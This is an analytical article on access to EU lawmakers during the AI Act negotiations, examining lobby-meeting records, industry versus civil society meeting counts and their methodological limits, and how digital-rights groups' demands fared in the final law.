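# Civil society and industry access to EU lawmakers on the AI Act: what the lobbying records show

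## How EU lobby meetings on the AI Act are recorded

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It regulates uses of AI according to their risk, banning a few, placing strict duties on those it classes as high-risk, and placing few or no duties on the rest. Companies, trade associations and non-governmental organisations lobbied on it for years, and the EU institutions publish lists of some of the meetings where they did so. Watchdog groups, above all the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, have used these lists to compare the access of industry (companies and their trade associations) with that of civil society (non-governmental organisations that lobby for a public cause, including consumer groups). The lists are direct evidence of access (getting a meeting with a decision-maker) but not of influence (changing the decision).

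The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each worked out their own version. In December 2021, Parliament appointed Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache as rapporteurs, the members who lead on a law. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had filed thousands of amendments by June 2022, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. The three institutions then settled the final text in trilogues, which are closed negotiations. Disagreement arose there in late 2023 over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), France, Germany and Italy reportedly resisted any regulation of these models,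 and Parliament's negotiators walked out. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, and the Council completed the adoption that May.

The most important groups on the civil society side are three digital-rights organisations, which campaign on privacy, surveillance and discrimination by technology. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of such organisations from across Europe. Access Now is an international group with staff in Brussels that also runs a helpline for activists and journalists under digital attack. AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, investigates automated decision-making and argues for rules on it.

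### Who has to publish a meeting

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of organisations that lobby its institutions. Parliament and the Commission started it jointly in 2011. The Council became an observer in 2014 and a full party in 2021, according to the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025), under an agreement on what the three institutions call a mandatory register. According to the European Parliament's (2021) summary of the agreement, lobbyists have to register only if they want to carry out certain activities, so "mandatory" overstates the requirement a little. An entry contains what the organisation declares about its interests, money and memberships. In *Who really has the EU's ear?*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno (2026) counted 17,269 entries, of which 47 per cent were companies and business associations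 and 27 per cent were NGOs.

The duty to publish meetings comes from other rules, which each institution sets for itself.

| Institution | Period | Who has to publish meetings with lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | December 2014 to December 2024 | Commissioners, their cabinets, directors-general |
| Commission | Since January 2025 | The same people, plus deputy directors-general, directors and heads of unit |
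| Parliament | July 2019 to October 2023 | Rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs, committee chairs |
| Parliament | Since November 2023 | All MEPs and their assistants |
| Council | Throughout | None of the national diplomats who negotiate, under EU rules |

While the Act was under negotiation, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014* and a companion decision of the same day required commissioners, members of their private offices (the cabinets) and the directors-general who head departments to publish their lobby meetings. The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency* puts that at around 400 people. The directors and heads of unit below them had no such duty. The decision on directors-general limited the duty to meetings that counted as a "bilateral encounter", and it let the Commission withhold an entry that could harm, among other things, sensitive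 commercial information.

In the European Parliament, the duty to publish lobby meetings depended on a member's role. On 31 January 2019, MEPs voted to require committee chairs, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs (the members who follow a law for the other political groups) to publish whom they met, according to EU Reporter's *Key MEPs to declare meetings with lobbyists*. The European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023) still had this arrangement in May of that year. Those office-holders "shall" publish their scheduled meetings for each report, while members in general "should", which in practice made publication optional for them.

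After Qatargate, the scandal over alleged corruption of MEPs by foreign states, Parliament voted by 505 to 93 in September 2023 to extend the duty to every member (European Parliament, *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*, 2023). The duty also covers assistants who act on a member's behalf. The change took effect on 1 November 2023, only weeks before the trilogue on the Act ended.

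The Commission followed with new rules after the AI Act had become law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) covers commissioners and their cabinets, and its *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) covers managers. Both are dated 4 December 2024 and have applied since 1 January 2025. Officials down to head of unit may now meet lobbyists covered by the register's rules only if those lobbyists are registered, and must publish minutes as well as the basic meeting entry. The definition of a meeting no longer includes the word "bilateral".

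The number of recorded lobby meetings has risen sharply. Transparency International EU's data from late April 2026, which Kergueno published that May, show 27,523 Commission meetings since December 2024, more than in the whole 2019–2024 mandate. MEPs and their assistants logged 63,518 in under two years, against 64,151 for Parliament's entire previous term. Wider reporting accounts for much of the rise, though lobbying may also have grown. Kergueno (2025) estimates in *New data, more corporate access?* that about 1,100 more Commission officials began publishing their meetings. The older figures, which cover the AI Act's negotiation, therefore describe only the top of the Commission and a partly voluntary sample of Parliament, and are not directly comparable with figures from 2025 or 2026.

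### From the room to a percentage

Suppose a lobbyist from AlgorithmWatch had an appointment with a shadow rapporteur on the AI Act in March 2023. The MEP would have to publish the meeting because it was scheduled, but she would not have to publish an unscheduled conversation in a corridor. She or her staff would enter the meeting on Parliament's website. MP of the Week's *Methodology & caveats*, the documentation of a small open-source tracking site, lists the fields in the current record: the MEP, the date, the capacity in which she acted, the subject and the organisation she met. The record also includes the organisation's Transparency Register number if it has one, and a reference to the law in question if the MEP supplied it. A commissioner's entry at the time would have appeared within two weeks of the meeting and given the date, the place, the subject, and the names of the commissioner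 and the organisation.

Parltrack, a free database of EU law-making that one person has run since 2011, gathers meeting entries by scraping, which means using a program to visit web pages and copy their contents. In its *Response to EP Inquiry* (2020), Parltrack told Parliament that it takes records of MEPs' meetings from Parliament's website and does not use the EU's open data portal. Integrity Watch EU, Transparency International EU's search site, takes records of Commission meetings from that portal and links them to the Transparency Register, so that each meeting appears with what the lobbyist has declared about itself. It also collects records of MEPs' meetings every day but does not link them to the register.

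Corporate Europe Observatory used Parltrack's data for its two counts of Parliament meetings on AI. Many entries lack a reference to the law that would link them to the Act, so the group searched for keywords. *Byte by byte* used a scrape of 12 October 2023 and counted a meeting as concerning AI if its "title" or "related" field contained AI, artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. This identified 277 of 12,924 meetings in 2023. Schyns had applied nearly the same test to a scrape of 16 January 2023, but also counted any mention of AIDA, Parliament's temporary committee on artificial intelligence.

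Anyone can repeat this method, but it includes some irrelevant meetings and misses some relevant ones. It includes meetings about AI in hospitals, or about AIDA's general report, that had nothing to do with the Act. It misses the AlgorithmWatch meeting if the shadow rapporteur wrote "exchange of views" and left the reference blank. Porche (2025) found in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* that this phrase is among the most common subjects in MEPs' entries. The Commission's list has a similar weakness. It used to classify meetings by topic, but according to Kergueno, the Commission abolished that field in 2024.

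Corporate Europe Observatory then used public sources to classify each lobbyist as academia and research, civil society, industry, a trade association or a public body, and left the category blank where it found nothing. AlgorithmWatch is easy to classify. Allied for Startups is harder, because it describes itself as a network of start-up advocates but its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Whether such an organisation is counted as civil society or as a trade association changes both percentages. Integrity Watch EU avoids these judgements by using the category each organisation chose in the register, but some of those choices are odd. Kergueno noted, for example, that the World Economic Forum labels itself an NGO.

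The choice of denominator also affects each group's share of meetings. Schyns kept the 36 meetings with uncategorised lobbyists in the total, which made every other share slightly lower. Integrity Watch EU counts attendances, so a meeting with three companies adds three to its total. All of these counts give a chief executive's hour with a commissioner no more weight than a junior lobbyist's twenty minutes with an MEP.

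### What stays out of sight

Both of Corporate Europe Observatory's scrapes date from before 1 November 2023, when publishing meetings was still optional for most MEPs. Even among the members who had to report their meetings, some did so only after Schyns contacted them. Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, the shadow rapporteurs of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, reported none, and no one else in their group reported any on AI. Assistants did not have to report meetings, although one of them told Schyns that clever lobbyists prefer to see the assistants, who do the drafting.

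Mandatory disclosure has made the records more complete, but gaps remain. A year into the new Parliament, Porche found 88 MEPs who had not declared a single meeting. Every Green MEP had declared at least one, but nearly 40 per cent of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group and the non-attached members had declared none. The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024) provide for penalties ranging from a reprimand to a suspension of up to sixty days, or longer for repeat offenders, but Porche saw no discernible consequences for those who ignored the rule. The missing entries probably skew the counts. Porche also found that MEPs on the left meet more with civil society and those on the right more with industry, so the published lists understate industry's share if the members who declared nothing follow the same pattern. This is a guess, since their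 meetings are unrecorded, and the 2025 pattern may not have held in 2022.

What was said in the meetings was even harder to find out. Before 2025 the Commission did not have to publish minutes, and Corporate Europe Observatory had to obtain them through freedom of information requests. Such requests do not cover individual MEPs. What OpenAI and Microsoft told the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak in 2023 is public because she chose to describe it to Corporate Europe Observatory.

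Parliament's meetings are hard to sort by type of lobbyist because MEPs may type an organisation's name freely, and Porche found that they did so for around half of the meetings. Transparency International EU, for example, appears under several names, only one of which is its official name in the register. Software cannot reliably match such entries to a category or a budget, and some have no match because MEPs may also meet unregistered lobbyists. Transparency International EU can therefore publish an NGO share for the Commission but no equally clear figure for Parliament.

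The Council is the biggest gap in the records, because governments had as much say over the final text as Parliament did. *Council Decision (EU) 2021/929* (2021) ties contacts with lobbyists to registration only for staff of the Council's General Secretariat. Participation is voluntary for the member states' Permanent Representations, the embassies to the EU whose diplomats negotiate. An EU official told Schyns that the representations' contacts are "a 100% responsibility of each member state". The French and Czech representations, which chaired the Council's talks on the Act in 2022, did not respond to a request for comment.

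Schyns gives one figure for the Council, that business lobbies outnumbered trade unions and NGOs thirteen to one, but it is not specific to the AI Act. It comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Business lobbies dominate secret channel to influence Council*, which looked at outside speakers in a single working party, on competitiveness and growth, over 30 months that fell mostly before the Commission proposed the Act. Of 80 speakers, 52 came from companies, trade associations or consultancies and four from NGOs and trade unions. This is good evidence of whom the presidencies invited to that working party, but who met the diplomats working on the AI Act remains unknown.

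National governments have not filled the gap. Vidal (2025) and a colleague spent over a year asking seven European governments for records of their meetings with large technology companies about AI. Spain refused to release minutes, saying they were internal notes, Denmark said it had held meetings but taken no minutes, and the German chancellery cited the effort involved. The Swedish government was more forthcoming and gave Corporate Europe Observatory papers that technology companies had sent to member states during the trilogues, including a 134-page table in which Meta set its own wording beside the drafts of the three institutions. Because Meta submitted the table in writing, even a complete list of the Council's meetings might not have included it.

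## What the meeting counts showed, 2019 to 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory published two reports on AI lobbying in 2023, which contain three counts of meetings. The February report, by Schyns, covers the 1,012 meetings on AI that MEPs declared between 2019 and mid-January 2023, which involved 551 different lobbyists. *Byte by byte*, from November, covers MEPs' meetings on AI from January to mid-October 2023 and, separately, those that senior Commission officials held that year. In each count, industry had at least four times as many meetings as civil society.

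| Count | All meetings | With industry | With civil society | Industry meetings per civil society meeting | Civil society's share of the two sides' meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) | about 130 (13%) | 4.3 | 19% |
| MEPs, January to mid-October 2023 | 277 | 185 (67%) | about 28 (10%) | 6.6 | 13% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) | 7.0 | 12.5% |

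The figure of 28 is an estimate, because *Byte by byte* reports only that civil society had one in ten of MEPs' meetings in 2023. The group itself gives industry's shares that year as 66 and 86 per cent, apparently because it dropped the decimals instead of rounding.

Counting only meetings with industry and civil society, the Commission and Parliament had almost the same split between the two. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release on the November report called the Commission's meetings "even more skewed" towards industry than Parliament's, and industry's shares of all meetings, 86 per cent at the Commission and 66 per cent at Parliament, seem to support that. But nearly a quarter of MEPs' meetings in 2023 were with academics, public bodies or lobbyists whom the group left unclassified, whereas the Commission count includes one meeting with academics and none with public bodies.

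*Byte by byte* also presents 2023 as a worse year for civil society in Parliament than the years before, but on weak evidence. At its earlier share of 13 per cent, civil society would have had 36 of the 277 meetings, about eight more than it had. The evidence for industry's gain, about thirty meetings, is stronger, but most of that gain corresponds to a fall in the combined share of academics, public bodies and unclassified lobbyists, from 31 to 23 per cent. Part of that shift may come from the method, since only the February count included mentions of AIDA. As a temporary committee with a general brief, AIDA may well have attracted more professors and officials than a draft law does.

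### Who met the MEPs

Some civil society groups did much better than the totals suggest. The February report lists the ten lobbyists with the most declared meetings on AI:

| Lobbyist | Type | Meetings with MEPs |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Company | 28 |
| BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation | Civil society | 18 |
| Microsoft | Company | 14 |
| Siemens | Company | 12 |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi) | Civil society | 11 |
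| Meta | Company | 10 |
| AlgorithmWatch | Civil society | 9 |
| Bosch | Company | 9 |
| DOT Europe | Trade association | 9 |
| Huawei | Company | 9 |

BEUC, which represents national consumer groups in Brussels, had more meetings than any company except Google, and EDRi had one more than Meta. Civil society representatives told Schyns that Parliament was more receptive to them than the Council was.

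Civil society's access was also more concentrated than industry's. BEUC, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch had 38 meetings between them, 29 per cent of civil society's total, while the seven companies and trade associations in the table had only 16 per cent of industry's. Industry's lead therefore comes less from a few giants than from the many companies and associations that met an MEP once or twice. Google, Microsoft and Meta, the focus of both reports, account for 52 of the 565 industry meetings, or about 9 per cent, although large technology companies also sit on the board of DOT Europe. Without BEUC's 18 meetings, industry's lead would rise to five to one.

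Access Now is not in the table, and neither report gives a figure for it. The lowest entry is nine meetings, so Access Now probably had eight or fewer under its own name. An MEP who met it together with another group may have recorded only one of the two groups.

*Byte by byte* says Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had "by far the most meetings" with MEPs in 2023, as in previous years. This does not match the group's earlier table, in which BEUC comes second and the American Chamber does not appear. OpenAI, which had just released ChatGPT, joined the leading lobbyists with seven meetings.

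The averages also hide sharp differences between the political groups. According to Schyns, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61 per cent of the meetings with industry but only 23 per cent of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left had 13 per cent of the industry meetings and nearly half of the civil society ones, while the Socialists and Democrats were more balanced. If "industry" here includes trade associations, the EPP and Renew declared about 345 meetings with industry and 30 with civil society, a ratio of more than eleven to one; with companies alone, it would be about eight to one. The Greens and the Left had nearly equal numbers of meetings with each side. Digital-rights groups thus had little trouble meeting MEPs who were likely to agree with them, but appear to have met far fewer of those whose votes they needed to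 win over. The figures do not show whether the EPP and Renew turned them away or received fewer requests from them.

### The Commission, and the change from 86 to 78 per cent

The Commission count is small, but it covers meetings with more senior people. In 2023, Google alone had ten meetings on AI with commissioners and their cabinets, while all of civil society had twelve. The top five lobbyists were all large technology companies. Meetings peaked in June and July, just after Parliament agreed its position and the trilogue began. The Commission's official role at that stage was to mediate between Parliament and the Council, and Corporate Europe Observatory takes the peak as a sign that lobbyists did not see the Commission as neutral.

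Industry usually has more meetings with the Commission than civil society does, but the gap was wider on AI in 2023. Brussels Signal's *NGOs gained influence under von der Leyen while companies lost theirs* (2025) reports an analysis by the news service Table.Briefings of the Commission's meetings on all subjects. In the 2019–2024 term, companies and business associations had 62 per cent of the meetings and NGOs had 22.2 per cent, a ratio of 2.8 to one. At that ratio, civil society would have had about 25 of the 96 meetings that the two sides held on AI in 2023, roughly twice as many as it had.

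The comparison is a little unfair to the officials who dealt with AI. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026), which cites the same 22 per cent, links civil society's prominence in that term to the Green Deal and Frans Timmermans, the commissioner in charge of it. Environmental groups may therefore have raised the average. Meetings on other technology laws would be a better comparison.

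The 86 per cent figure is somewhat uncertain. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) repeated it in December, as did Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. But in an article published just before Parliament's final vote in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put industry's share of the same officials' meetings on AI in 2023 at 78 per cent, and did not explain the change. A joint press release by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and its French and German counterparts then gave the new figure as "78% of senior Commission officials" meeting industry, presumably by mistake, since that would be a share of officials rather than of meetings.

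The two figures may differ because they cover different periods. The first dates from November 2023, so it leaves out the last weeks of the year, while the second may cover all twelve months. That would require an unusual end to the year. Even if industry had only half of the additional meetings, there would have to be about thirty of them to bring its share down to 78 per cent, and there had been only 97 in all the months before. The group may instead have reclassified some lobbyists. Moving eight of the 84 industry meetings into another category would produce 78 per cent without any new meetings.

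Industry had a large majority of the meetings on either figure. The ratio of seven to one is much less certain, because the March article gives no share for civil society. If civil society had all of the remaining 22 per cent, industry's lead would be only about 3.5 to one. The safer claim is that industry had about four-fifths of the meetings or more.

### Testing the figures

Both reports counted meetings on AI in general as well as meetings on the AI Act, because their keywords matched both. The February count also begins in 2019, well over a year before the Commission proposed the Act. Some descriptions of the reports nevertheless present the meetings as being on the Act. The payments news site PYMNTS carried a summary of the February report, worded as the group's own, that mentions "at least 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests on the AI Act". The group's press release in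 November likewise described MEPs' meetings as being on the Act.

The 2023 figures probably reflect lobbying on the Act itself more closely. MEPs held 277 meetings, 225 of them before Parliament voted on its position in June and 52 in the four months after. The busiest month was March, with 67, when MEPs were proposing obligations for general-purpose AI. The summer recess explains some of the drop after the vote, but a vote on one law should not have made so much difference if most of the meetings had been about AI in general.

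Doubts about how to classify meetings matter less. If all 36 unclassified meetings in the February count were with civil society, its share would rise from 13 to 16 per cent and industry's lead would shrink to 3.4 to one; if they were all with industry, the lead would be 4.6 to one. Adding the 127 or so meetings with academics and think tanks to civil society's total would cut the lead further, to 2.2 to one, but would be hard to justify because these bodies do not necessarily lobby for a public cause. Schyns points out that large technology companies fund a good deal of academic work on AI, as well as think tanks such as the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels.

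Voluntary disclosure is a more serious problem, since the missing meetings were probably tilted towards industry. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Teixeira, Hinds and Pearson (2022) analysed 28,344 meetings that MEPs had published over three years. Green MEPs published an average of 111.8 meetings each, Renew members 60.8, EPP members 27.2 and Identity and Democracy members 2.5. The study also found that many office-holders who were required to publish their meetings did not. In *Legislative Transparency in the European Parliament*, Font and Pérez-Durán (2022) found that MEPs were more likely to disclose meetings if the rules obliged them to, if their party was socially liberal or green, and if their country had stronger safeguards against corruption.

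If the EPP and Renew declared only half of their meetings on AI, and the undeclared half had the same mix of lobbyists, adding the missing meetings would give industry about 910 meetings and civil society about 160. The ratio would be 5.7 to one instead of 4.3 to one. The true correction may be smaller, since Renew's members published more than most. It could also be larger if MEPs left out meetings that might embarrass them, a possibility that Font and Pérez-Durán raised but did not test.

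None of the counts includes the requests that MEPs and officials turned down. If ten companies ask for a meeting for every NGO that does, a ratio of four company meetings to one NGO meeting would mean that NGOs' requests were accepted more often. The Transparency Register allows a crude check. Its 2026 entries include about 1.7 companies and business associations for every NGO, a much lower ratio than in any of the counts. But the register covers every subject, and the mix of organisations interested in AI may be quite different. *Who has access?* (Kappert, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Twente, used Integrity Watch EU's data to test several standard explanations of why some groups got access on the AI Act and others did not, and confirmed none of them. The sample was small, and Kappert warns against generalising from it.

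A count of meetings on AI also leaves out the contacts that make such meetings easier to get. One parliamentary assistant told Schyns that a company like Microsoft has a team in Brussels, an office a hundred metres from Parliament and regular meetings there, so it already has connections when a law such as the AI Act arrives. The count excludes meetings with national governments too. According to the March 2024 article, the German start-up Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries in Berlin between June and November 2023, including at least one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. There is no matching figure for German civil society, so this figure does not show whether industry had more access.

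Corporate Europe Observatory is also a party to the dispute. It wants large technology companies shut out of lobbying, as tobacco companies have been in public health, and the figures it chose for its headlines did not include BEUC's second place. But it published the data on MEPs' meetings, so a critic could recount them. Schyns asked the technology companies named in the February report for comment. Google and Meta did not respond, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" the request. The Commission did not answer a separate request about industry's ties to its expert group on AI. Neither report contains a reply to the meeting figures.

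## What civil society asked for and what the law says

Civil society's requests on the AI Act are public, so anyone can compare them with the law. That comparison is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, although lawmakers may have granted some requests because they already agreed with them.

Digital-rights groups made most of their requests in joint statements. Ten organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, drafted the first, and 115 signed it in November 2021. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists its demands. In May 2022, 53 organisations wrote to MEPs on behalf of Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric surveillance; the letter is in Statewatch's *EU: MEPs called upon to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2022).

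The statement with the most signatories dates from July 2023, when the trilogue was getting under way. AlgorithmWatch's *Final EU negotiations* puts the number at 150, and Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* gives the full text. Access Now's *EU policymakers: regulate police technology!*, a statement from that September, dealt only with police, migration and security agencies. Its 115 signatories included individual academics. Corporate Europe Observatory signed both statements.

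The table compares eleven requests with the 2024 Act as it stood before the amendments that Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) adopted in June 2026. A request counts as won if the law grants it, partly won if the law goes further towards it than the Commission's 2021 proposal did, and lost otherwise. Parliament's position is the one MEPs approved in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

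| Request | Parliament, June 2023 | The 2024 Act | Result | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban live biometric identification in public | Ban | Ban for police only, with exceptions | Lost | Governments |
| Ban retrospective biometric identification | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | No ban, some safeguards | Lost | Governments |
| Ban emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education | Partly won | Governments |
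| Ban biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Ban | Ban on a shorter list, with a police exception | Partly won | Governments |
| Ban predictive policing | Ban, including predictions based on location | Ban only on predictions based solely on profiling | Partly won | Governments |
| Ban risk profiling of migrants | No ban | No ban | Lost | Governments; Parliament did not take it up |
| No exemption for national security | No exemption | Full exemption | Lost | Governments |
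| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Required | Required of some users, with exceptions for police | Partly won | Governments, on the police exceptions |
| Rights to complain and to an explanation | Both | Both | Won | None identified |
| Remove the Article 6 exception | Kept a version of it | Kept, with conditions | Lost | Industry |
| Clear duties for general-purpose AI | Duties | Duties, with much of the detail left to a voluntary code | Partly won | Industry, France, Germany, Italy |

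### Biometric surveillance and predictive policing

The Reclaim Your Face letter is a good test because it asked for three specific changes to one provision. The Commission had proposed to ban police from using live remote biometric identification in public, with exceptions. This technology identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The signatories wanted the ban to cover private companies and all public bodies, to include identification from recorded footage, and to have no exceptions. Parliament's position came close to granting all three.

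The final Act contains none of these demands. The ban in *Article 5* (2024) still covers only live identification "for the purposes of law enforcement". The exceptions, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, include preventing an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and finding people suspected of listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Retrospective identification remains legal, under safeguards that EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and their partners think police could easily circumvent. Their joint analysis, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), objects that one safeguard appears to let police use the technology on suspicion of any crime, and says existing data protection law sets a higher threshold.

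Some campaigners fear that the partial ban will make matters worse. According to European Civic Forum's *Packed with loopholes*, national authorities had already used data protection law to prohibit particular uses of facial recognition, and governments may now use the Act to legitimise those uses through national legislation. The risk is real, but a government would first have to get such a law passed, which gives opponents another chance to stop it.

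Civil society did better on some practices that the Commission had not proposed to ban. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling. Parliament had wanted broader bans on both. Police may still use emotion recognition, software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries, and personal risk scores that rest partly on evidence other than profiling.

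The third new ban concerns biometric categorisation, or sorting people by traits inferred from their bodies. Article 5 prohibits using biometric data to infer someone's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Parliament's list also included gender, ethnic origin and citizenship. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reports that more than 20 groups were still asking the Commission to add ethnicity and gender identity in January 2025. The joint analysis understates what the groups won by describing this ban as covering only workplaces and education, a limit that does not appear in Article 5.

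These bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Security, migration and redress

The Council added an exemption for AI systems that governments or companies develop or use solely for national security. The July 2023 signatories asked negotiators to reject it, without success. Amnesty International and its partners argue that a government could now invoke national security to introduce mass biometric surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. They also argue that EU law requires governments to justify such exceptions case by case.

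The requests on migration failed earlier, in Parliament. Its position did not ban risk profiling of migrants or the forecasting tools that authorities use to stop people from arriving, though it added some border systems to the high-risk list. Under the final Act, police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and AI in the EU's large migration databases does not have to comply until 2030. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now described the result to Computer Weekly as "a separate parallel framework" for these authorities.

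Fundamental rights impact assessments are probably civil society's most important addition to the Act. Civil society groups asked for them in the 2021 statement, and Parliament voted for them. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess possible harm to people's rights before they use a high-risk system. They must list the risks and say what they will do if harm occurs, but they have no explicit duty to decide whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. Late in the talks, negotiators removed a requirement to consult civil society and the people affected. Police and migration authorities do not have to publish even a summary of their assessments.

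The Act also gives people a right to complain to a national market surveillance authority and a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. The joint analysis criticises the Act for not letting people appoint an organisation to represent them and for not letting public interest groups complain on their own account. The second criticism seems mistaken, because Article 85 allows any natural or legal person to complain, and an association is a legal person.

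### The Article 6 exception and general-purpose AI

The Commission originally proposed that every AI system with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or education, should count as high-risk. The final law lets providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, decide that their own system is an exception. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

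- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so software that ranks job applicants by their personal traits could not qualify for the exception. Software that converts applications into a standard format could qualify. A provider that uses the exception must document its reasoning, register the system and show the documentation to national authorities on request, but it does not need their approval first.

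The July 2023 signatories wanted to restore the Commission's original rule. They warned that the exception would encourage larger companies to under-classify their own systems. Parliament was less helpful to them on this than on biometric surveillance, since its own position already made high-risk status depend on a "significant" risk. The conditions in the final text narrow the exception, but the provider still makes the initial decision. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) call the exception a "filter" and refer to "self-assessment by the provider".

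The signatories had more success with general-purpose AI models. They wanted clear duties for the developers, so that smaller companies building on the models would not carry most of the burden. The Act contains such duties, including one to document energy consumption, despite resistance from industry and from the French, German and Italian governments.

### How the groups judged the result

Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024), published on the day of Parliament's final vote, called the law "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement". The joint analysis, published three weeks later, was only slightly milder. It welcomed the impact assessments and the new bans but found "significant and disappointing loopholes" in all of the bans. Aszódi's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), published for AlgorithmWatch, gave the same verdict. When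 the Act entered into force that August, EDRi said it had "not really" put people and human rights at the centre.

EDRi had been much happier with Parliament's position in June 2023, calling it "in many ways a win for fundamental rights" (EUbusiness, 2023). The groups were therefore comparing the final Act with a text that had included most of the bans they wanted.

Civil society groups look more successful when the final Act is compared with the Commission's proposal. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a university book chapter, notes that the Act contains more bans than the proposal did, and says that EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and similar groups "played an important role" in safeguarding fundamental rights.

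### Does unequal access explain the results?

Parliament voted for most of the bans that civil society wanted, even though industry had more than four times as many declared meetings with MEPs as civil society did, so the number of meetings does not seem to have decided the outcome.

Reclaim Your Face describes one case in which access may have mattered. In May 2022, its member organisations met several leading MEPs, including both rapporteurs. One of the rapporteurs, Dragoș Tudorache of Renew, announced afterwards that he would propose a wider ban on biometric identification. Renew declared few meetings with civil society. But the campaign says Tudorache had also heard the views of colleagues in most of Parliament's political groups, several of whom had already promised amendments for a full ban. He may have changed his position because he saw that a majority favoured a wider ban.

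Four of the five losses in the table concern police, border or security agencies, and governments were the main opponents. ARTICLE 19's open letter *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights*, signed by 60 organisations and 26 experts during the last trilogue, said member states were pushing to allow mass biometric surveillance and most predictive policing, and that pressure also came from "security industry lobbyists". Interior ministries can influence the Council without lobby meetings because they belong to the governments that negotiate there.

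Large technology companies were less obviously opposed to limits on biometric surveillance. The Reclaim Your Face letter, signed by Statewatch and others, says that Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had adopted their own moratoriums. Not all governments initially opposed limits either. The letter also says that Germany's governing coalition had called for an EU-wide ban and that Italy had introduced a moratorium on public facial recognition. Better access to national governments might therefore have helped civil society more than further meetings with MEPs. But the Council's records are too thin to show who met those governments or to rule out that security companies helped change their positions.

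Unequal access is a more plausible explanation for the Article 6 exception. Industry stood to gain from it and had far more meetings, and the joint analysis attributes it to "heavy industry lobbying". But the analysis comes from the losing side and does not trace the wording to any company's proposal. Lawmakers may also have had their own reasons to spare simple tools from heavy duties. On general-purpose AI, industry had the same advantage in meetings and the support of three governments, but still did not avoid binding duties.

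### What research adds

The best evidence of what each side wanted is *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), which analyses 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation, held about a year before it proposed the Act. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated six concerns about AI and the importance of six mandatory requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight.

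| Average score | Business | NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI | 3.92 | 4.60 |
| Importance of mandatory requirements | 4.18 | 4.72 |

NGOs wanted stricter rules, and the gap between business and other respondents was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Technology companies were not significantly more opposed to strict rules than other businesses. But business also rated the requirements as important on average, so their presence in the Act is weak evidence that civil society defeated industry. The two sides may have disagreed more about bans, which these questions did not cover, and some companies probably became more hostile once they saw a draft law.

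The consultation is also a better check on the meeting counts than the Transparency Register, because everyone who responded was interested in AI rules. The sample contains 201 businesses and business associations and 109 NGOs, including consumer groups. This ratio of 1.8 to one is close to the register's, so the larger number of interested companies probably doesn't explain all of industry's lead in meetings.

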